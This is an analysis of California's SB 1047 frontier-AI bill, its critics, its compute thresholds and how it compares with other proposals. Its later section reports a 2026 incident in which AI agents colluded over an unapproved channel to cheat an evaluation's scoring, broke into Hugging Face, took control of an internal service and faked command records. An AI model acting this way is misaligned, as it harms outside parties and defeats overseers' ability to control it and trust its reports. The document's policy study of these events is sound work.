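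Supporters left the bill open to criticism by describing its purpose inconsistently. Wiener told Lofgren that existential risks were not the bill's focus, but in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had recommended it as a strong framework for oversight given the risk of human extinction.

Later evidence is stronger for cyberattacks and autonomous harm than for biological harm. The 2025 laboratory trial did not detect that AI helped novices on its main measure, so the biological danger remains uncertain. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, which makes it much harder to call cyberattacks and autonomous harm theoretical. However, no publicly reported case has come close to meeting SB 1047's definition of critical harm.

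The August amendments kept CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes on the list of dangers, so anyone who considered these dangers imaginary still had the same objection. But the amendments limited civil penalties for breaches of the safety duties to cases of harm or imminent threat. If the dangers never arrived, the law's burden would have been mostly paperwork. Newsom disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve".

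### Training compute as a measure of danger

Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large model used for basic tasks.

In a post on the veto, Mowshowitz did not believe the first reason. He noted that Newsom had earlier worried the bill would have a "chilling effect", and argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered small models. Mowshowitz may well be right about Newsom's motives, but that doesn't answer Newsom's point.

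A better answer is that leaving out some dangerous models is a reason to add them rather than to exempt the rest. On basic functions, Mowshowitz argued that the bill regulated whether a model was safe to release, and that people can put a released general-purpose model to almost any use. He also warned that rules on uses would burden many more businesses. As an example, he quoted the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who noted that companies seeking California government contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

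#### What researchers found

The Assembly committee's analysts had acknowledged the weakness of a fixed compute threshold. They thought it possible, but unlikely, that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. A later model trained with only 10^25 operations might be able to cause one, and models trained with 10^26 might be harmless.

Researchers disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds to work well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute is a useful first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but should not alone determine a developer's precautions.

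SB 1047 used compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended, with a threshold that determined who had to run tests. The appropriate safeguards then depended on the risk. But the threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach it.

#### Models below and above 10^26 operations

Two models released soon after the veto support Newsom's concern. The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes:

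6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3% of the computing power set as SB 1047's threshold. A month after releasing V3, it released R1, a further-trained version of V3, and reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming.

The other model, the Arc Institute's Evo 2, is a specialised one of the kind Newsom described. It belongs to the family of models that researchers used to write the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion units of DNA:

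6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

SB 1047 would not have covered Evo 2, but Biden's executive order would have, because the order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Newsom could have asked for a similar provision. It would have addressed much of his concern about specialised models, though the bill would have had to drop its $100 million cost condition for them.

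The threshold would still have covered some of the largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. By mid-2025, however, compute had become a less reliable guide to capability, even among models from the same company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had focused more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

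#### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable by doing more computation while answering a question. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, and reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students with one attempt at each. With the same training, the model scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring method to choose among 1,000 attempts.

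SB 1047's duty to test for later modifications could have dealt with much of this for covered models. The bill would have had no effect on a model below the threshold, however much computation someone used to run it.

The $100 million condition would have exempted more models as computing prices fell. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an NVIDIA H100 achieves in training, performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. The bill would have stopped covering a model trained with just over 10^26 operations once such a chip rented for less than $1.44 an hour.

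NetChoice objected that nobody could determine an average market price for cloud computing, because large customers negotiate their own terms. This uncertainty would have mattered only for models costing close to $100 million, and the bill required developers to make only a reasonable estimate.

None of the August amendments changed the threshold for newly trained models, so Newsom's objection still applied in full, and it has gained support since. The objection justifies a lower threshold for biological models and a power to add models that perform unusually well in tests, but it is a poor reason for having no testing duty at all.

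### Open-weight models

Critics claimed that the bill would end the release of open-weight models. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media. Li wrote that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would not build on software that someone else could turn off.

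The bill never clearly required this. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to models outside the original developer's control. Wiener told Lofgren the same, but he overstated how clear the text was. Brookings explains that the June version covered "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, only if they were under the developer's control, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Li therefore had some basis for her reading. The August amendments added the missing limit, so her objection no longer applied.

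The argument about liability was more serious. A developer can't control what people do with published weights, and Brookings notes that someone could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that might be held liable for what others did with its model might keep the weights private. Meta said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to what each could do to cause or prevent harm.

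Mowshowitz replied that the original developer would be liable only if its own lack of reasonable care caused or materially enabled the harm. Mowshowitz also argued that a developer should not publish a model's weights if it could not take reasonable care because anyone could turn the model into a weapon. Mowshowitz thus conceded part of the objection, since SB 1047 could have kept private the weights of models whose dangerous abilities no safeguard could contain after release. Whether that is a drawback depends on how dangerous such models are, not on how courts would have interpreted the bill.

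Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open-weight models but not yet restricting them. The report covered the models and evidence available at the time, whereas SB 1047 mostly concerned later models.

OpenAI has since shown that a developer can test the effects of changes that other people might make to its model and that it can't control. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level. Such a test can miss methods that other people discover later, but it is close to what SB 1047 would have required for covered models.

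The amendments made smaller concessions on liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener presented the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to open-source developers' concerns. But companies such as Meta could still have been liable for harm caused by altered copies of their models. Their objection still applied, but only to covered models and to harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

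### Start-ups and companies leaving California

On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote the most detailed letter on costs. The firm argued that the bill would burden start-ups, expose their officers to criminal charges and drive companies out of California. Opponents made similar claims in public, some less carefully. The table compares four of the claims with the bill's text.

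| Critic | Claim | Text at the time | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | New programmers would have to predict every use of their models | Duties applied only above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and concerned critical harms | The same limits |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law | Only people who did a very large amount of fine-tuning became developers | Fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million |
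| Andreessen Horowitz | Company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury | Correct | Wiener removed the perjury penalty |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The attorney general could order a model's shutdown | Only a court could order it | A court could still order a developer to stop using a model |

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But it had counted the operations used for their entire training, while the threshold applied only to those used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm argued that early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, citing the amounts they had raised from investors. A company can raise far more than $100 million without spending that much on computing for a single model.

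Some of the firm's other points were better. It expected lawyers to advise developers to list every conceivable risk in their annual statements, which would make the statements less informative. It also disputed supporters' claim that the bill added little to existing liability. California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have a contract, so the bill could have made developers pay in cases where ordinary law would not.

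Most of the harm to start-ups would have been indirect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many start-ups use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. If Meta had stopped publishing its best weights, these companies would have suffered even though the bill placed no duties on them. Lofgren and Eshoo added that rules for only a few large firms might give those firms too much influence over the regulator. That is a real risk, but the large firms did not seem to expect an advantage, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to the bill.

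Estimates of the cost to companies with duties under the bill were rough. Mowshowitz cited an online prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit costing less than $500,000, which is 0.5% of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model. He acknowledged that few people had traded in the market. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, said the amended bill was "likely" a feasible burden for companies like itself.

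#### Evidence on relocation

Lofgren worried that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, and noted that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe. Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), and said people had also made it about California's privacy law. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving its head office.

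Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of California. A court would probably have applied the bill to any company offering a covered model to Californians, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by adding one sentence.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no major developer appears to have left the state because of it. xAI sued over Colorado's AI act, and legislators replaced the act before it took effect. So far, companies have had more success challenging state laws than they could have had by relocating.

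This is only modest evidence about SB 1047. SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, so companies have less reason to avoid it than they would have had to avoid SB 1047. The laws in New York and Illinois are too recent to provide much evidence.

The August amendments addressed this objection more fully than the one about size. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that AI companies had warned loudly that start-up founders would go to jail, and the amendments removed the perjury provision behind that warning. They also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have charged developers fees. The audits and the risk of large damages remained, but only for companies able to spend $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one.

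### State or federal law

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it wanted Congress to regulate frontier models. It argued that CBRN risks are national security matters, that federal agencies have the necessary expertise, and that states would compete with them for a small number of specialists. It also argued that differing state laws would slow innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the bill would duplicate federal work.

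The point about expertise is sound, because federal testers can see classified information about weapons that a state attorney general normally can't. But this is a reason to use federal advice, which the bill required developers to consider.

Supporters also preferred a federal law but didn't expect one. Wiener wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Bengio and colleagues described Congress as gridlocked, and Anthropic feared that it would not act in time.

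OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 listed three federal bills that it supported: the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act on access to research computing, and a bill on AI education. None became law in that Congress. None would have required developers to test their models, because the first relied on voluntary cooperation and the other two dealt with different subjects. More than two years after the veto, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models.

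Andreessen Horowitz made the objection on constitutional grounds. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. The firm relied on a 2023 Supreme Court case in which pork producers challenged California's ban on selling meat from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states. The justices kept this test, but the producers lost and the ban stood. SB 1047 would certainly have faced a lawsuit, but the case did not make it likely that the law would be struck down.

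No amendment could have satisfied people who wanted only a federal law, but removing the Frontier Model Division weakened the complaint about competition for specialists, since California would have needed fewer of them. Newsom did not accept the federal-only position, and he signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### Whether testing was too immature

Lofgren argued that developers had no standardised evaluations to determine whether a model could cause a critical harm. The eight House Democrats who asked for a veto called the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "still in their infancy", as Roll Call (2024) reports. Meta complained that the bill required meeting standards "that don't exist".

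Wiener pointed to the Seoul commitments and to NIST's July 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models. He added that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never act. The NIST guidance was only a draft, so Lofgren was right that settled standards did not exist.

The science of testing AI systems is immature, which is a strong argument against a law that sets a fixed test, such as a passing mark on a virology exam, but SB 1047 did not set one.

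The argument is much weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because that duty depends on what people can know and do at the time. A developer with poor tests can combine several, ask outside experts to look for failures, add safeguards when the results are unclear, or release the model to fewer people at first. Anthropic took this kind of precaution when it added extra protections for Claude Opus 4 without waiting for a perfect test.

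A standard of care still leaves developers unsure what precautions the law requires. Two sensible companies might take different precautions, and neither could be sure before release that a court would accept its choice. After a disaster, a judge or jury may also think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

This argument is stronger against enforcement before harm than against liability afterwards. A court acting before harm would have had to predict which precautions would work, while a court acting afterwards could at least examine how the failure happened. Anthropic made a similar distinction. Even after the amendments, it worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and that the attorney general could still seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

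The amendments removed most of the remaining objection. Lofgren had complained on 7 August that the bill tied developers to NIST and industry guidance that did not yet exist. Under the final text, developers only had to consider that guidance, and they could wait to specify their tests until they had trained the model and knew more about what it could do.

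## How the proposals compare on coverage, tests and penalties

Under SB 1047, developers would have chosen their own tests and been held responsible for the results later. Other bills took different approaches to testing and covered different systems and harms. The table compares proposals to test, license or restrict companies' AI systems. It leaves out Senator Markey's bills and California's infrastructure study, which placed duties only on government, and Colorado's act, which dealt with discrimination.

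| Proposal | Coverage | Harms that count | When the duty begins | Who runs the test | Who can stop a release | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Privacy, civil rights, deepfakes, election interference | Not specified | Developer, with audits by a licensing body | Licensing body, on unspecified grounds | Not specified, apart from private lawsuits |
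| New York A8195 | Software able to cause significant harm | Almost any harm to people, government or the environment | Before operation | State officials, who examine source code after licensing | Secretary of state | Up to 7 years in prison for a forbidden system |
| S. 3312 | Systems in listed sensitive uses | Harm to safety or legal rights in those uses | Before deployment | Deployer | Commerce Secretary, after an intentional violation; a court | Up to $300,000 or twice the product's value |
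| Hawaii SB 2572 | Any AI product | Anything "unsafe", a term left undefined | Before deployment | Developer | Unclear; possibly a state office | A daily fine of unspecified size |
| S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 | No compulsory coverage | Mainly threats to national security | Never | Government, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Nothing |
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and comparable harms, all on a large scale | Before training | Developer | Developer first; then a court, at the attorney general's request | Up to 10% of the training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages |
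| S. 5616 | Over 10^26 operations, if Americans can use the model | CBRN and cyber risks | During training for security standards, before release for the test | Developer, using the government's test | Under secretary of commerce | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a banned model |

The proposals that covered the most kinds of AI system had the vaguest tests. Hawaii's bill would have covered both spam filters and frontier models, and no single test suits both. SB 1047 and S. 5616 would have covered only a few very large models, so their sponsors could write more specific duties, but those duties would not have applied to developers of dangerous smaller models.

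The penalties are hard to compare because SB 1047's maximum depended on the cost of training the model, while S. 5616's fine grew with each day of violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation of SB 1047 was $10 million, which the federal fine could have reached in ten days. For a $1 billion model, the federal fine would have taken 100 days to reach the SB 1047 maximum. The conditions matter more than the amounts, because California could have collected its penalty from a developer only after harm or an imminent threat, while the federal fine would have applied to any breach, including failure to file a report.

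### Harms and the power to prohibit

SB 1047 covered serious crimes that a model commits with little supervision, while S. 5616 limited testing to CBRN and cyber risks. Suppose a loosely supervised agent telephones people, pretends to be their bank and collects $600 million. This would be a critical harm under SB 1047. Under S. 5616, the government could not have tested for this fraud, and the under secretary could not have prohibited a model because of it, unless officials interpreted "cyber" broadly, since the bill doesn't define the word. The senators chose this limit deliberately, since the bill puts it in a separate clause headed "Limitations".

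The bills also differed in who decided whether a model was too dangerous and how long that decision lasted. Under S. 5616, the under secretary could prohibit a model before release, but only as the outcome of the 90-day review, and had no clear power to reopen the case if someone discovered a new danger later. SB 1047 left the first decision to the developer, but its ban on unreasonable risk continued to apply after release. S. 5616 would therefore have been stronger than SB 1047 before release, which is the more important stage for an open-weight model, but weaker afterwards.

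Both bills took into account whether a model adds to what a person could do without it. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources, according to the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). S. 5616 would have measured a person's ability to create a threat without a covered model.

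Suppose a public library holds a complete laboratory protocol that few novices can follow, and a model doubles the number who succeed by explaining it more clearly. Under S. 5616, that would count as an increase over the baseline. Under SB 1047, the developer could argue that any resulting harm was not a critical harm because all the information was public. That argument would fail if the model had also corrected the novices' mistakes, since that advice was not in the library.

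S. 5616 would have tested whether a model changes what people can do, which is the better test because information is dangerous only if it has that effect. SB 1047's test, whether the information was already public, was easier to apply. A court could check published sources, while federal officials would have needed to run trials with people. Neither test is much use when a model causes harm that nobody asked it to cause.

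### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, and no human had directed the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold with stronger safeguards.

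OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026; summarised under the same title in Greenblatt, 2026), followed six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents running in separate test environments used an unapproved channel to help each other cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked so that they could trick it.

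OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face's account that the agents also accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The break-in was serious but fell far short of a critical harm under SB 1047.

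OpenAI had warnings before its agents compromised Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating improperly, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It tightened its controls and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

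#### SB 1047's rules on testing

Whether SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's models depends on their training compute and cost, which OpenAI rarely discloses. Even if they were covered, the bill's ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk would probably not have applied to measuring a model's hacking ability, because it exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation".

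The bill doesn't define "reasonable". OpenAI could have argued that testers must switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The attorney general could have replied that the evaluation stopped being reasonable when OpenAI restarted it after agents had taken over an internal service. Even if a court had agreed with the attorney general, it would still have needed to find an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

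Exempting evaluations was sensible, because otherwise a developer that suspected its model was dangerous could not legally have tested it to find out. But the drafters should have paired the exemption with an explicit duty to contain models during tests. The nearest provision required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and it had no exception for evaluation. The attorney general might have argued that secure containment was one of these measures. OpenAI could have answered that the provision was in a list of duties to meet before training, so it did not govern a later test.

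#### The 72-hour reporting duty

The reporting duty fits the incident better. Two of the bill's categories seem to match: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. But the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. Read literally, this excludes an incident that only reveals an existing risk. A court might have found an increase here because the agents obtained and shared working credentials for another company's systems. The exclusion looks like a drafting mistake, since a reporting rule is most useful when it uncovers hidden dangers. Adding "or reveals" would have fixed it.

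The deadline would have depended on when OpenAI knew enough to believe that a reportable incident had happened:

- If the 72 hours ran from 20 July, the report was due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement.
- If they ran from 5 July, the report was due on 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's servers.

A report on 8 July would have been far more useful, but the attorney general would have had more trouble showing that the events of 5 July increased the risk of a catastrophe. A report would not have stopped the tests by itself, because the attorney general would still have needed a court order.

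OpenAI might also have faced a penalty if a court had treated copying private data as theft. But the attorney general would first have had to prove that OpenAI violated the act, for example by not following its own protocol.

Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, but the bill's text gives little reason to think it would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the campaign group Encode, stressed the lack of audits. The limits on METR and Redwood's investigation support him. OpenAI did not pay them, but under their agreement with the company they did not assess its safeguards or its response. SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess the developer's internal controls, but an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and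 July.

#### S. 5616 and the other proposals

S. 5616 would have done less, because its test and review applied only when a developer wanted to give people outside the company access to a model, and OpenAI had no such plan for the research model. The public could not use that model either, so it may not have been covered at all. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been tested before release if it was above the compute threshold, but a test of hacking ability would not have predicted its conduct.

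The bill did not require incident reporting, but it let officials set standards for red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques" to reduce cyber risks during development. They could perhaps have used this power to require better isolation of covered models during testing.

S. 5616, the only federal bill of 2024 with a power to block releases, would have missed the model mainly responsible for the attack. The senators chose to start the review at release, although MIRI had warned them in 2024 that a model could do harm earlier. This weakens the argument, still made by opponents of SB 1047, that federal regulation was the better way. Ro Khanna, one of the eight House Democrats who had asked for a veto, made this argument to Mission Local and said he did not regret his request.

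New York's A8195 came closest to describing what the agents did. It would have banned systems that obtain sensitive data in breach of hacking laws, even if that was not their main function. But only someone who knowingly operated such a system would have committed a felony, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack anyone.

#### State law in 2026

California's SB 53 was in force by July 2026, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

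In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had been more cautious, calling the answer "arguably" no. They found that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, so only the fourth, on models that deceive their developers, could cover the break-in. They doubted that the break-in met every part of that rule.

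They and Snow reached their conclusions before METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August. The investigators found that agents had faked the record of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied. This makes deception easier to argue than it was in July, but the fakes were obvious tests, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The state would also have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" for the world would have supported that argument but not settled it.

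Even a compulsory incident report would have contained little information. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

This gap was largely deliberate, because California's legislators narrowed SB 53's reporting rules before passing it. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and an agency to be able to update the rules. OpenAI also asked for a stricter law in August, proposing that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

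The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws instead. On 16 November he sued two OpenAI entities for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that they had tested models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

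Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking court orders to end them. The orders could matter more than the money. If a court grants them, he will have achieved under existing law part of what SB 1047's supporters thought required a new statute, though only after an attack.

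### A biology model trained with 10^24 operations

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations, a little under half of what Evo 2 required, and publishes the weights. Neither SB 1047 nor S. 5616 would have covered it, because it used only 1% of the compute that both bills set as their threshold. It would also have been far too cheap for SB 1047. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training would cost:

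10^24 ÷ 10^18 = $1 million

This gap looks like poor drafting in S. 5616, because the bill names biology models but leaves out the lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for them. This model exceeds that threshold tenfold.

The gap in SB 1047 exists because Wiener added the $100 million condition to spare small developers, which include university laboratories.

SB 1047 would still have addressed the misuse of the biology model by a novice working through a large chatbot. Developers of covered models would have had to explain how they tested for later modifications, including giving a model access to tools. The chatbot's developer would therefore have been expected to test whether it could operate the biology model, and could have been liable if the chatbot materially contributed to a catastrophe. But the bill would not have applied to a trained virologist who used the biology model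 directly.

How much this gap matters depends on how dangerous such models are, and there is little evidence about that. This is a reason to keep the duties on small laboratories light, but requiring them to test a model before publishing its weights would add little to those duties.

Other proposals would have covered the model. Hawaii's bill would have required proof that the model was safe. The Center for AI Policy's draft statute would have put it at the bottom of the medium-concern tier, which required registration and monthly tests. S. 4178 would have directed officials to consider how their voluntary tests applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

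SB 53 doesn't close the gap, because its compute threshold is far above the compute used to train the model and its main duties apply to companies with large revenues. The new federal rules on DNA synthesis are a more relevant check, but they apply only to buyers with federal life-sciences funding.
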